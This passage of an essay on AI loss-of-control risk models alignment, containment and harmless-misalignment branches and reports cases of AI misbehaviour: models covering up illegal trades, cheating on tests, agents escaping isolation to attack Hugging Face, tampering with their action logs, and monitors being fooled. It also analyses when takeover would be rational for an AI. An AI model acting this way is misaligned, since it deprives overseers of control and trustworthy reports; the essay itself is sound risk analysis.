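Adding the three chances would wrongly give 75%. The slowdown affects a by changing the other numbers. If it raised the chance for human research to 30% and for AI research to 40%, a would be about 71%. If a forecaster gives such a slowdown a one-in-five chance, the weighted average of 58% without it and 71% with it is about 61%. So even a slowdown that would help a great deal changes the estimate only slightly if it is unlikely to happen.

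### Why some researchers became more optimistic

Ordinary training looks much more promising now than it did in 2020. In 2019, leading computer scientists were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values. The most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, mastered Go by playing against itself, without any exposure to human ideas. Language models instead start by learning to predict an enormous amount of human writing. After this stage, called pretraining, they have a good understanding of what people mean by words such as "harmful".

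Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, thinks this is nearly enough. He told Transformer that he left his job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He gives his reasons in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025). He had expected heavy training by trial and error to produce models that chase rewards in ways nobody intended. This happened less than he feared, and the models mostly got better at doing what developers wanted.

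One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is an Apollo Research experiment in which a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers and then covered it up. The rate of misbehaviour fell to almost zero when the model's instructions strongly discouraged this, and rose to almost 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He concludes that the model was trying to guess what its managers wanted. He also cites work by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a model against a lie detector and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

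Readers of the essay disputed its description of models as honest. One complained that models invent quotations and disable tests they can't pass. Another pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks even when told not to. Others attributed the invented quotations to incompetence. These failures count against the claim that developers can already get the behaviour they ask for, though they don't amount to a plan to seize power.

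His other main argument is that developers can fail to align a model and then try again. Researchers used to fear that they would have to align a dangerously powerful system on the first attempt. Garriga-Alonso expects many attempts, because progress has been smooth and new models cost so much to build that no single one will get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else.

David Dalrymple (davidad) changed his mind even more sharply. He was then running an AI safety programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

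Dalrymple explains why in Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (2026). He thinks the best models are now "in the right basin", a metaphor from dynamical systems. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. Similarly, he thinks a model that starts with a decent understanding of goodness will get better as it reflects on its values and helps to train its successors. In *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour, he says the best models entered this basin somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

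Dalrymple doesn't think that every kind of training leads to alignment. He favours methods in which a model grades answers against written principles. He is wary of relying heavily on automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests, because models can learn to fool the checker. He considers OpenAI's o3, which he associates with the second approach, further from robust alignment than Opus 4.5. If he is right, "default" is misleading, because the result depends on which training method a company chooses. That would also make it harder to meet the fourth requirement, that every developer that matters gets alignment right.

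By the time of The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview from July 2026, his estimate had dropped below 5%. He divides what remains into five risks:

- he is wrong that models converge on wisdom;
- solar farms compete with food crops for land;
- somebody uses AI to cause a biological catastrophe;
- a country launches a first strike with an untested weapon;
- two powerful and violent coalitions go to war.

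Only the first is plainly a failure of alignment. An AI system that obeys its user perfectly could help to cause the biological catastrophe.

Dalrymple's 5% does not imply a 95% chance that humans keep control. He thinks biological humans will inevitably lose power gradually, which he considers not necessarily bad, and he calls it an "anti-goal" for recognisably human systems to keep control of the long-term future. His figure is not an estimate of a either, because he expects rogue AI systems to spread despite everyone's efforts and hopes that a coalition of well-behaved ones will hold them back. In the three-branch tree, this is containment, which matters because the fourth requirement has failed.

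His evidence is also hard for anyone else to assess. It comes largely from long conversations in which he tests each new model for wisdom, and he says it is so personal "that I can't even transfer the evidence". Other people can try the same thing, but it would be difficult to tell from conversation whether a model understands goodness or has only learned to sound wise.

### Why others are not persuaded

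The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that alignment is improving. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that more capable models also follow their developers' specifications better. He is especially encouraged that models can monitor other models, since he sees no significant sign of them scheming or colluding. This monitoring has let alignment keep improving past the point where people could check everything themselves, but he thinks the stakes are rising faster than alignment is improving.

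AI models can become more reliable and still do more harm in total. Suppose one model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and its users give it 1,000 tasks a day. Its successor is twice as reliable, so they trust it with 10,000 a day. The number of harmful actions rises from one a day to five, and each may do more damage because the tasks are more important.

Barak doubts that developers can leave the rest of the research to AIs. He expects progress to require repeated experiments and a great deal of computing power, rather than a single clever idea that an AI could discover. Meanwhile, companies will keep deploying the models in riskier settings. He also has little hope for a pause, because he thinks it is infeasible and isn't confident that governments would use the time well. Dalrymple, who supported international governance in 2023, now opposes a pause because he thinks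 freely available models are already close to dangerous abilities and the world needs aligned systems quickly to defend against them.

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, is much more pessimistic. He can't see how the probability of extinction could be below 25% on the current path, mainly because of how people are handling the problem. He thinks AI companies are acting more like the world did in response to COVID than like the Apollo programme, whose engineers rehearsed even remote possibilities. By his count, work on making AI more capable gets over 100 times as much investment as work on making it safe. Companies that have a plan intend to have AI solve alignment, which he regards as an untried method for a problem of unknown difficulty.

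This is good evidence about the third and fourth requirements, but weaker evidence about the first two, because careless companies could still succeed if the problem turned out to be easy. Some researchers have suggested that alignment may be about as hard as inventing the steam engine. Dickens replies that even this would be dangerous if the first serious mistake were fatal. Inventors had been building steam pumps for decades before Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. His vehicle had no brakes, which pumps don't need, and he allegedly drove it into a wall.

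If alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, Dickens estimates off the cuff that there is a 10% chance misaligned AI causes extinction. The first two requirements are met by assumption, so the 10% has to come from failing to meet the last two, for example because a company rushing to beat its rivals skips work it knows how to do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research likewise thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try.

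The three-branch formula shows roughly how far apart Dickens and Dalrymple are. If the other two branches keep their earlier values, h = 0.3 and c = 0.5, and extinction is treated as equivalent to losing control, Dickens's 25% implies that a is about 0.29, while Dalrymple's 5–8% implies that it is between 0.77 and 0.86. Neither would accept these as his own estimate, because extinction is only one way of losing control and Dalrymple's figure includes misuse. They may also disagree about containment. But if they disagreed only about alignment, Dalrymple would have to think it nearly three times as likely to succeed as Dickens does.

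Several people who work on alignment at the leading companies are somewhere in between. Jan Leike of Anthropic says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because today's models aren't really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial problem and that nobody has yet seen how current methods will cope with it. The optimism of January had not become a consensus by September 2026, when an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, as Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The same month, Paul Christiano, who helped develop one of the main methods of training language models to behave well, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic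 researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

### Would AI systems have reasons to oppose people?

Some of the doubts don't depend on how training is going. Cappelen and colleagues argue that powerful AI systems would probably come into conflict with humanity even if they had nothing against it. Computing takes energy and materials, which are scarce, and Cappelen and colleagues note that more capable organisms tend to use more resources. People also plan to stay in charge of the AI systems they build, and a system with its own goals would have a reason to resist anyone who might switch it off or change those goals.

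People and companies compete for land and energy all the time, and they usually settle it by paying. An AI system competing with people for resources would have reason to fight only if it expected to gain more by taking them than by trading. The argument that such competition leads to conflict is therefore fairly weak for systems of roughly human ability, which could lose a fight and would have plenty to gain from trade. It is stronger for systems far beyond human ability, because people would have little to offer them and no way to punish them.

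The point about human plans to control AI depends on the system already wanting something its developers don't. If developers build a system that wants to be corrected when it is wrong, it will have no reason to resist their plans to correct it. So the argument can't show that alignment will fail. It does show that developers need more than an absence of hostility, since a system that merely doesn't care about people could still interfere with what they are doing or find them in its way.

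Cappelen and colleagues use the argument to lower the chance of alignment, but indifferent systems count as non-threatening in the three-branch tree, so there the argument mostly lowers h. A forecaster who uses it to lower both a and h double-counts it.

They also argue that indifference wouldn't last, because if a company built an AI that flew off into space without hurting anybody, its engineers would go back to work and build one the company could use. Dalrymple thinks commercial pressure helps alignment, because customers don't want misaligned products. Both arguments are plausible, but customers can reject only the misbehaviour they notice, so a system that behaves well until it has a chance to take power would still sell.

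They also worry that companies will train AI workers to advance one firm's interests at the expense of others. Such a system could seriously harm people outside the firm. But as long as it follows its owner's wishes, the conflict is between humans, and humans still have control.

Partial success at alignment could leave people alive but powerless. A commenter on *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* suggests that chatbots may end up "weakly aligned", caring about humanity roughly as much as people care about one another. They wouldn't want to kill anyone, but they wouldn't give up much for humanity's sake. If they designed their successors, those successors might keep people safe but run everything themselves. A forecaster could therefore be right that extinction was unlikely and still be wrong to expect humans to keep control.

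### What today's models can show

Present models show that training on human writing can give a system a detailed understanding of what people value, and that developers can use this understanding to shape its behaviour. These results count towards the first requirement, but the second is about systems that don't exist yet.

Pessimists also expected weak models to behave well. The forum post *genericmodel's Shortform* argues that the continued success of current training methods was predictable three years ago, so it should change people's minds only a little. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, can illustrate how small the change might be. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that today's methods will carry over to far more capable systems. The forecaster thinks well-behaved models now are 95% likely if the methods will carry over and 80%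 likely if they won't, because the trouble would come later. Seeing well-behaved models then raises the 50% to just 54%. If pessimists had given good behaviour a 30% chance instead of 80%, the same evidence would have raised it to 76%.

With the first set of numbers, seeing models behave badly would lower the estimate from 50% to 20%. Failures at this stage are therefore much more informative than successes. The record is mixed, since models that follow instructions well in everyday use have also broken into outside companies' systems during tests.

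The biggest gap in the evidence is that no present model could take over if it tried. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* argues that people can rely on current models largely because they lack the ability to seize power. It also sees this as a reason for hope, because if progress is gradual, the first systems to transform the economy may be quite limited in other ways. They could do a great deal of alignment research while still too weak to be dangerous.

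In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith discusses the worry that training produces a mix of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards. In familiar situations, a system with such drives would behave just like one with the intended goals. Its behavior might differ only when it became more powerful or met something unlike its training.

Garriga-Alonso answers that people can read much of what current models write while they reason, and have never seen one scheming to take over the world. He thinks models this bad at hiding their thoughts would have revealed such a plan. This is reasonable evidence against a secret plan in 2025 models, but weaker evidence about later ones, because a system has little reason to think about taking over while it has no chance of succeeding. The written reasoning may also leave out some of what happens inside the model.

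So much depends on whether developers can keep finding and fixing failures as systems improve. Suppose there are ten more generations of models before the most capable ones arrive, and each has a 5% chance of a failure that would be disastrous if missed. If researchers catch none of these failures, the chance of getting through all ten generations is 60%. If they catch and fix four out of five, it rises to 90%, which is why Garriga-Alonso's argument about repeated attempts should be taken seriously. But if more capable systems are better at hiding their failures, and researchers catch only two out of five, the chance falls to 74%.

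## The branch in which misaligned systems are contained

In the containment branch, a dangerous failure gets past the researchers, but people keep control by detecting what the misaligned system is doing, restricting what it can reach, correcting it or shutting it down before it takes power. The chance that this works when it is needed, c, is 95% based on the superforecasters' answers and 60% based on Carlsmith's.

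Cappelen and colleagues call this branch "oversight" and say it requires people to be able to detect and disable a system that is planning to destroy them. If people detect 95% of attempts and can stop 95% of those they detect, they stop about 90%. Restricting systems' access helps with the rest, because a system that can't reach anything important can't take over, even if nobody has detected its plan.

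Containment can work before deployment or after an incident. Before deployment, a company tests a system for dangerous behaviour, limits its access, and does not release it if the results are bad. After an incident, people have to notice what happened, stop the system, repair the damage and keep its successors from doing the same. Carlsmith's fifth premise is mostly about containment after an incident, since by that point the systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

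Suppose prevention stops 80% of dangerous systems, and correction stops half of those that get through. The probability of containment, c, is then 1 − (0.2 × 0.5), or 90%. The estimate for correction is less certain than the one for prevention, because a system that expects its operators to shut it down has a reason to hide the incident or obstruct them. If that lowers the chance of correction from 50% to 10%, c falls to 82%.

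### How long containment has to last

Humans can keep control through containment alone only if every attempt by the dangerous systems to take control fails for as long as those systems exist. If containment has the same chance p of failing each year, the chance that it lasts n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares two constant annual risks with one that grows and one that shrinks.

| Yearly chance of failure | Still holding after 20 years | Still holding after 100 years |
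|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 82% | 37% |
| 2% every year | 67% | 13% |
| 1% at first, growing by a tenth each year | 56% | 0% |
| 5% at first, halving each year | 90% | 90% |

The shrinking risk starts at 5% a year, compared with a constant 1%, but over 11 years or more it gives containment a better chance of holding. Its yearly risks add up to only 10 percentage points however long the forecast runs, so containment has about a 90% chance of holding permanently. The total for a constant risk grows without limit, so even 0.1% a year leaves only a 37% chance of containment lasting a thousand years.

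The same formula gives a rough check on any value of c. If dangerous systems arrive around 2030 and the forecast ends in 2070, a 95% chance that containment lasts all 40 years implies a yearly failure rate of about 0.13%. A 60% chance implies about 1.3%. Neither the superforecasters nor Carlsmith expressed c as a yearly rate, but readers may find it easier to judge whether companies and governments could keep the risk to about one in 800 every year than whether containment has a 95% chance of lasting 40 years.

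### Can oversight be reliable enough?

Cappelen and colleagues think long-lasting containment is unlikely. They argue that nearly every safety measure has a bottleneck that can fail. A company might require a person to approve an AI system's use of weapons or vital infrastructure, but that person could miss something. A shutdown switch might not work. The people who write the monitoring software and the regulations also make mistakes.

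These small risks add up over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. For containment to have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, its probability of failing each year must be at most about one in 10,000. The systems also keep getting more capable, and measures that contained earlier ones may fail on their successors.

More capable AI could also improve safety measures, and if it improved them fast enough, the yearly risk would shrink as in the last row of the table. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures won't always improve as fast as the danger grows. Occasionally a new capability will appear that existing measures can't handle, creating a dangerous period until somebody fixes them. Suppose there is one such period every decade, each with a 5% chance of disaster, and no risk in between. Containment then has a 60% chance of lasting a century and less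 than a 1% chance of lasting a millennium.

They also doubt that developers would ever stop at a safe level. If today's systems are safe, researchers will build more powerful ones, and a company with a perfectly contained system will be tempted to loosen its restrictions a little to gain a lot more power.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones through nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The estimates come from four games, including a debate and a search for flaws that one model has planted in code. The total gap in ability was 400 Elo points, which in chess means that the weaker player scores about one point in every eleven games. Oversight succeeded an estimated 52% of the time in the debate game and 9% to 14% of the time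 in the other three, and the rates fell when the supervised systems were stronger still.

A company has more options than a player in one of these games. It can restrict what a system can do, check its work repeatedly and refuse to deploy it. The results are therefore a poor guide to the value of c, but they support the claim that oversight gets harder as the gap widens. Success rates of 9% or even 52% are also far below what Cappelen and colleagues require.

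Cappelen and colleagues' argument is weaker if the yearly risks are strongly correlated. Suppose a forecaster thinks the safety measures are equally likely to be sound, with no risk, or flawed, with a 2% risk every year. The risk in the first year is 1%, but the chance that containment lasts a century is 57%, compared with 37% for a constant 1% risk, because sound measures stay sound. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this when they say that small risks accumulate if they are not perfectly correlated. New kinds of AI system would keep weakening the correlation, though, since measures that are sound for one kind may be flawed for the next.

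### Containment as a bridge

The best reply to the reliability argument is that containment only has to last until somebody solves alignment, not for thousands of years. People can then replace the dangerous systems with ones that don't need restraining.

Suppose that each year containment has a 2% chance of failing and, if it holds, researchers have a 10% chance of solving alignment. The probability that nothing decisive happens in a given year is 0.98 × 0.9, or 88.2%, and then the same thing repeats the next year. Summing over all the years gives the chance that alignment comes first:

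P(alignment before failure) = (0.98 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 83%

If alignment were never solved, the same 2% yearly risk would make containment almost certain to fail eventually. Halving that risk to 1% raises the chance that containment lasts until alignment is solved from 83% to 91%, and so does doubling the yearly chance of solving alignment to 20%. Halving the yearly chance of solving alignment to 5% lowers the figure to 71%. A forecaster who treats containment as a temporary measure until alignment is solved therefore can't estimate c without also estimating how quickly alignment research will progress.

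This success belongs to c and not to a, even though alignment finishes the job, because the misaligned systems were already in use.

Many people who work on containment see it as a temporary measure. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* accepts that containment becomes infeasible once systems are capable enough. The plan is to use contained systems to help develop trustworthy ones, then hand over nearly all the work of managing AI risk, including aligning successor systems, to the trustworthy systems, which would remain answerable to humans. Redwood Research would hand this work over to systems only slightly more capable than it requires, because smarter ones are harder to align and more likely to be scheming.

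If the handover starts well, Redwood Research tentatively guesses that the AIs have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over outside threats such as rival AI projects. Multiplying 90% by the 83% above gives about 75% for the whole bridge. Starting well is a demanding condition, because the AIs must not be scheming and must do good work on problems where nobody can check the answers. Redwood Research says handing over in a rush would be hugely risky and buying more time would be much better.

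Companies could use contained systems to build stronger ones instead of to solve alignment. Containment would then have to last longer, and the yearly risk would grow. The argument that developers won't stop at a safe level still applies here, over years instead of millennia.

### How much of the risk does containment address?

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth argues that even very good containment would leave most of the danger in place. He expects systems of roughly human ability that can do useful research to come first, followed later by superintelligence. Containment research deals with early systems that scheme against their developers. Wentworth considers 2–20% a sensible range for the chance that such scheming succeeds, but he expects most of the risk to come from the stronger systems that follow.

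The disaster he considers typical doesn't require AI systems to scheme. A company asks its early systems how to align a superintelligence, and they produce what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The researchers can't test it without building the superintelligence they fear. They might examine the early system, correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, and so trust its answer. They then build the superintelligence and find out too late that the answer was wrong.

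In a simple model of the estimate, let s be the chance that early systems take over, and t the chance that humans lose control to later systems if the early ones don't take over.

P(loss) = s + (1 − s)t

Perfect containment of the early systems would reduce s to zero and lower the total probability of loss by s(1 − t). If s is 10% and t is 80%, the total falls only from 82% to 80%, because in most cases where containment prevents an early loss, humans lose control later anyway. If t is 10% instead, the total falls from 19% to 10%. People who agree on the danger from early systems can therefore disagree about how much containing them would help, because they disagree about t.

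Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of the main proponents of containment research, replied that Wentworth had described its limitations reasonably but hadn't shown that it should get less than, say, 20% of AI safety effort. He thought that preventing early systems from escaping or sabotaging research was "quite robustly good". He also counted getting useful research out of scheming systems as part of the field, and expected its techniques to reduce the risk from moderately superintelligent systems too. He had no detailed numerical estimate, partly because it would require forecasting how powerful AI will develop.

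His point about sabotage matters because it connects the two stages. If scheming systems spoil the research meant to make superintelligence safe, they raise t as well as s. If containing them also lowers t from 80% to 70%, the probability of loss falls from 82% to 70%, six times the improvement in the earlier calculation. But containment can't stop an honest system from producing bad research, and Shlegeris agrees that getting good work out of systems that aren't scheming is a different problem.

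Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two of them had identified their central disagreement but never argued it out. He expects scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. They disagree less about vastly superintelligent systems, which Redwood Research doesn't expect to contain either. For both sides, then, the value of c depends largely on whether people can make good use of the time before such systems arrive.

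In 2026, safety researchers debated another reason for favouring alignment work. The argument is that containment prevents takeover only by systems strong enough to take over without safeguards but too weak to do so with them. If AI progress passes through that range in six months, containment prevents takeover for only six months. Alignment methods might work over a wider range, because developers would shape a system's goals through training instead of trying to outwit a system that already opposes them. This assumes that training doesn't teach the system to hide its real goals, which is one of the main points the two sides dispute. The argument also undervalues containing systems below that range, which are too weak to take over but could still sabotage work on their successors.

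In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, alignment researcher Mark Xu argues that effort should shift from alignment to control until an extra unit of work reduces the risk by the same amount in either field. He guesses that this would mean a split close to 50/50 among his readers, and suggests that any alignment researcher reading the piece has about a 45% chance of doing more good by switching.

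Xu's advice is compatible with a low c. If few people work on containment, one more might achieve a lot even if containment is unlikely to work. A likely branch, by contrast, might already have all the researchers it can use.

### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, most evidence about containment came from experiments and games. Then AI agents got into real systems during a series of security tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet.

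As far as the investigators could tell, none of these systems was trying to take over. The OpenAI agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, and the Claude models were trying to complete their exercises. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Strictly speaking, c is about systems much closer to a rogue AI. But a company would rely on the same isolation and monitoring against a rogue AI, so how well those measures worked here is still informative.

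There is a strong case that containment failed at prevention. Isolation broke down even though the systems had no plan to seize power. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. The configuration error explains only some of what happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions in that test too.

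Detection was slow as well. Anthropic found one of its incidents in August, seven months after it happened, because an earlier search had missed the records. Its pre-release testing had not shown misalignment this severe. When it later tested new monitors, some missed the most serious incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the situation as a simulation.

There is also good evidence that the failures were limited. Scientific American described the disclosed damage from the Hugging Face attack as limited. In Anthropic's four cases, each model worked alone, kept to its assigned task and did not try to hide what it had done. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards for the tests, and found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. In a simulated version of one scenario, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time,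 compared with about 30% for two newer models.

It is harder to show that anyone has corrected the underlying problem. Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for real situations because the newer models correctly stated that they were in a simulation before doing anything harmful. It also could not find a single root cause for the faulty reasoning in the worst case. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the METR investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes. He also notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether a developer's countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

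A forecaster should therefore lower the estimate for prevention more than the one for correction. In the example at the start of this section, cutting prevention from 80% to 60% and leaving correction at 50% reduces c from 90% to 80%. The successful clean-up is no reason to raise the estimate for correction much, because these systems resisted it little. However, METR found that the OpenAI agents had tried to tamper with records of their own actions, mainly to fool the automated scoring. People would need some of the same records to find out what a rogue system had done.

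Incidents like these could still make containment safer in the long run if companies learn from them and the yearly risk falls. They might also lead governments to ban more powerful systems. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if developers couldn't have avoided it with a small change. The 2026 incidents had a clear cause, but the damage was small, and a configuration error sounds easy to fix.

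Successful containment might make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and ten years later a more powerful system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. In the tree, the 2030 success counts in favour of containment, but it also lowers the chance that humans avoid the danger by never building the later system.

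## The branch in which misaligned systems pose no threat

Containment matters only if a misaligned system would try to take power and might succeed. Many misaligned systems may not meet both conditions. A coding agent that lies about having finished its work is acting against its developer's intentions, but it doesn't endanger human control if it has no use for power or no means of getting it. Carlsmith's answers put h, the probability that misalignment is harmless, at 35%, and the superforecasters' put it at 75%. That gap of 40 percentage points is larger than their disagreement about either of the other branches.

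A misaligned system can be harmless because it lacks the ability to take over, because it cares about nothing beyond its current task, because it wants little that power would help it get, or because it does better by cooperating. Only some of these reasons would still hold if the system became much more capable, so a forecaster needs to know which ones h depends on.

### When would a takeover attempt make sense?

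Some years after his six-premise argument, Carlsmith set out three groups of conditions that an AI system would have to meet for trying to take over the world to be rational by its own standards.

The first group concerns agency. The system has to be able to plan, and its plans have to drive what it does. It has to stick to them, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. It also has to consider taking over. A person fetching a coffee doesn't think of conquering the world to make sure they get it, and would reject the idea at once if they did.

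To pose a threat, the system must also care about what happens in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be useful. If it has five minutes to fetch coffee and can't take over in that time, power won't help. Carlsmith considers this time requirement a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk, which often assume that AI systems will care about the entire future. Training a system to make money over the next year doesn't obviously make it care that far ahead.

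The last group concerns incentives. The system compares its best plan for taking over with its best option that doesn't involve taking over. The result depends on how content it would be with the peaceful option, how much it would value the world it had taken over, how much it minds what it would have to do to take over, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

A small example shows how these fit together. Let B be the value the system places on its best peaceful option, S the value of a successful takeover after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the methods, and F the value of a failed attempt. If p is its chance of success, an attempt is worth making only if

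p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

When S is greater than B, p must exceed (B − F) / (S − F). The numbers below are invented, and F is 0 throughout.

| The system | B | S | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious and unhappy with its situation | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Fairly content | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Fairly content, and dislikes lying and killing | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| Very content, with little use for power | 95 | 90 | No chance is high enough |

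The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith points out that this makes sense only if the takeover has very little downside for the AI. A system that is already 99.9% sure its paperclip exists has almost nothing to gain, so even a 1% chance of getting shut down and losing the paperclip should deter it.

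He concludes that the classic argument relies heavily on some systems being able to take over very easily and in many different ways. For such a system, the risk of failure hardly matters, and if it objects to one method, it can choose another. The details of what a system wants become much more important if takeover is harder or there are fewer ways to do it.

### Which reasons last?

A useful test is to set p to 100% and see whether the system still prefers the peaceful option. The very content system in the last row does. The other three don't, so each is safe only until its chances are good enough. Inability and fear of failure both fail the test because neither gives a system a reason to behave once it would probably win.

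Systems with modest goals belong in this branch, but they won't necessarily stay in it either. Greater ability can raise S as well as p. A system that dislikes killing may find a plan in which nobody dies, or one in which people die in a way it doesn't count as killing. It may also become able to take over without giving up what it liked about the peaceful option. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who wants to spend the week with their family and make one paperclip. They won't leave home for a month-long campaign of conquest, but they might conquer the world if they could do it from the kitchen table. Developers can also replace a modest system with a more ambitious one, because ambitious systems may be more useful.

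The argument for lasting cooperation is that war is wasteful. An AI could sell its work and buy most of what it wanted, and if it tried to conquer, other AI systems as well as people would resist. Most people trade with their neighbours rather than attack them, even though few fully share their neighbours' values. Developers could strengthen this incentive by giving AI systems more of what they want, which would raise B.

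Trade is attractive partly because the other side can fight back or has something to offer. Modern humans had similar reasons to get along with the Neanderthals, but the Neanderthals still died out, probably in large part because of modern humans. Peaceful trade could also end with AI systems owning nearly everything, a passive loss of influence that is not counted in the three-branch tree.

### What happens when a reason expires

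In the first illustrative tree, with a = 0.5, h = 0.3 and c = 0.5, non-threatening misalignment accounted for 15 percentage points. Suppose 10 of those points come from systems that are too weak to take over and 5 from systems with modest goals. If the weak systems' successors are strong enough to do so, the 10 points belong in other branches.

| Outcome | Inability holds | Inability expires | Inability expires and c falls to 0.3 |
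|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved in time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Non-threatening misalignment | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Containment | 17.5% | 22.5% | 13.5% |
| Loss of control | 17.5% | 22.5% | 31.5% |

In the middle column, half of the 10 points move to containment and half to loss of control, because containment works half the time. The last column is more realistic, since systems strong enough to be a threat are also harder to contain. Loss of control rises by 14 points in that column. Half of the increase comes from systems that were previously too weak to be a threat, and half from systems that were already dangerous and have become harder to stop.

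A forecast that runs to 2070 should therefore put very little weight on AI systems being unable to take over, since that inability will probably end in 2030. It deserves even less weight in Carlsmith's tree, because APS systems are highly capable by definition, though some could still be too limited to take over. Anyone who accepts the superforecasters' 75% has to believe that most misaligned APS systems will have modest goals or good reasons to cooperate, that people will keep the damage small, or that progress will stall soon after such systems arrive.

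### How developers and evaluators argue from inability

To argue that a system is unable to cause a particular disaster, a developer or outside evaluator works out what abilities it would need, then gives it easier tasks of the same kind. If it fails those, it presumably can't cause the disaster. miclchen calls this the simplest type of safety argument. Testers don't need to know the system's goals, but they do need to get its best performance out of it, and they may not manage to.

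METR's 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the standard example of this branch, but it is now out of date. The model's limit of about 2 hours 40 minutes on software tasks was well short of what it would need to do AI research by itself or to survive on the internet without human help. By June 2026, the same kind of test no longer gave a clear answer, because the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating (METR, 2026). eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports a limit of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The second figure is beyond the range where METR trusts the test.

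That month METR (2026) also gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit on what the model could do, but the tasks weren't hard enough. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, and it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and focus on the wrong measures of success. Those observations are reasonable grounds for METR's judgement, but they are much weaker evidence than a test the model clearly fails.

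The most recent equivalent is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A year earlier, an evaluator could point to a wide gap between what a model could do and what would be dangerous, but METR and Anthropic can now reasonably disagree about whether a model has crossed the first warning threshold.

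METR's own recommendations have moved in the same direction. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying a developer's internal incidents, how much AI is speeding up its research, and whether its agents could get away with serious harm. The last question is still about ability, but the answer depends on the safeguards around the agents.

### The ability to plan in private

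Misaligned AI systems may already be capable of causing small-scale trouble inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR judged that such agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. This is far from taking over the world, but a takeover might need a first step of this kind.

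80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing an evil Claude. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, METR (2026) noted that monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plot almost immediately. It concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, since they do much of their planning in writing that monitors can read.

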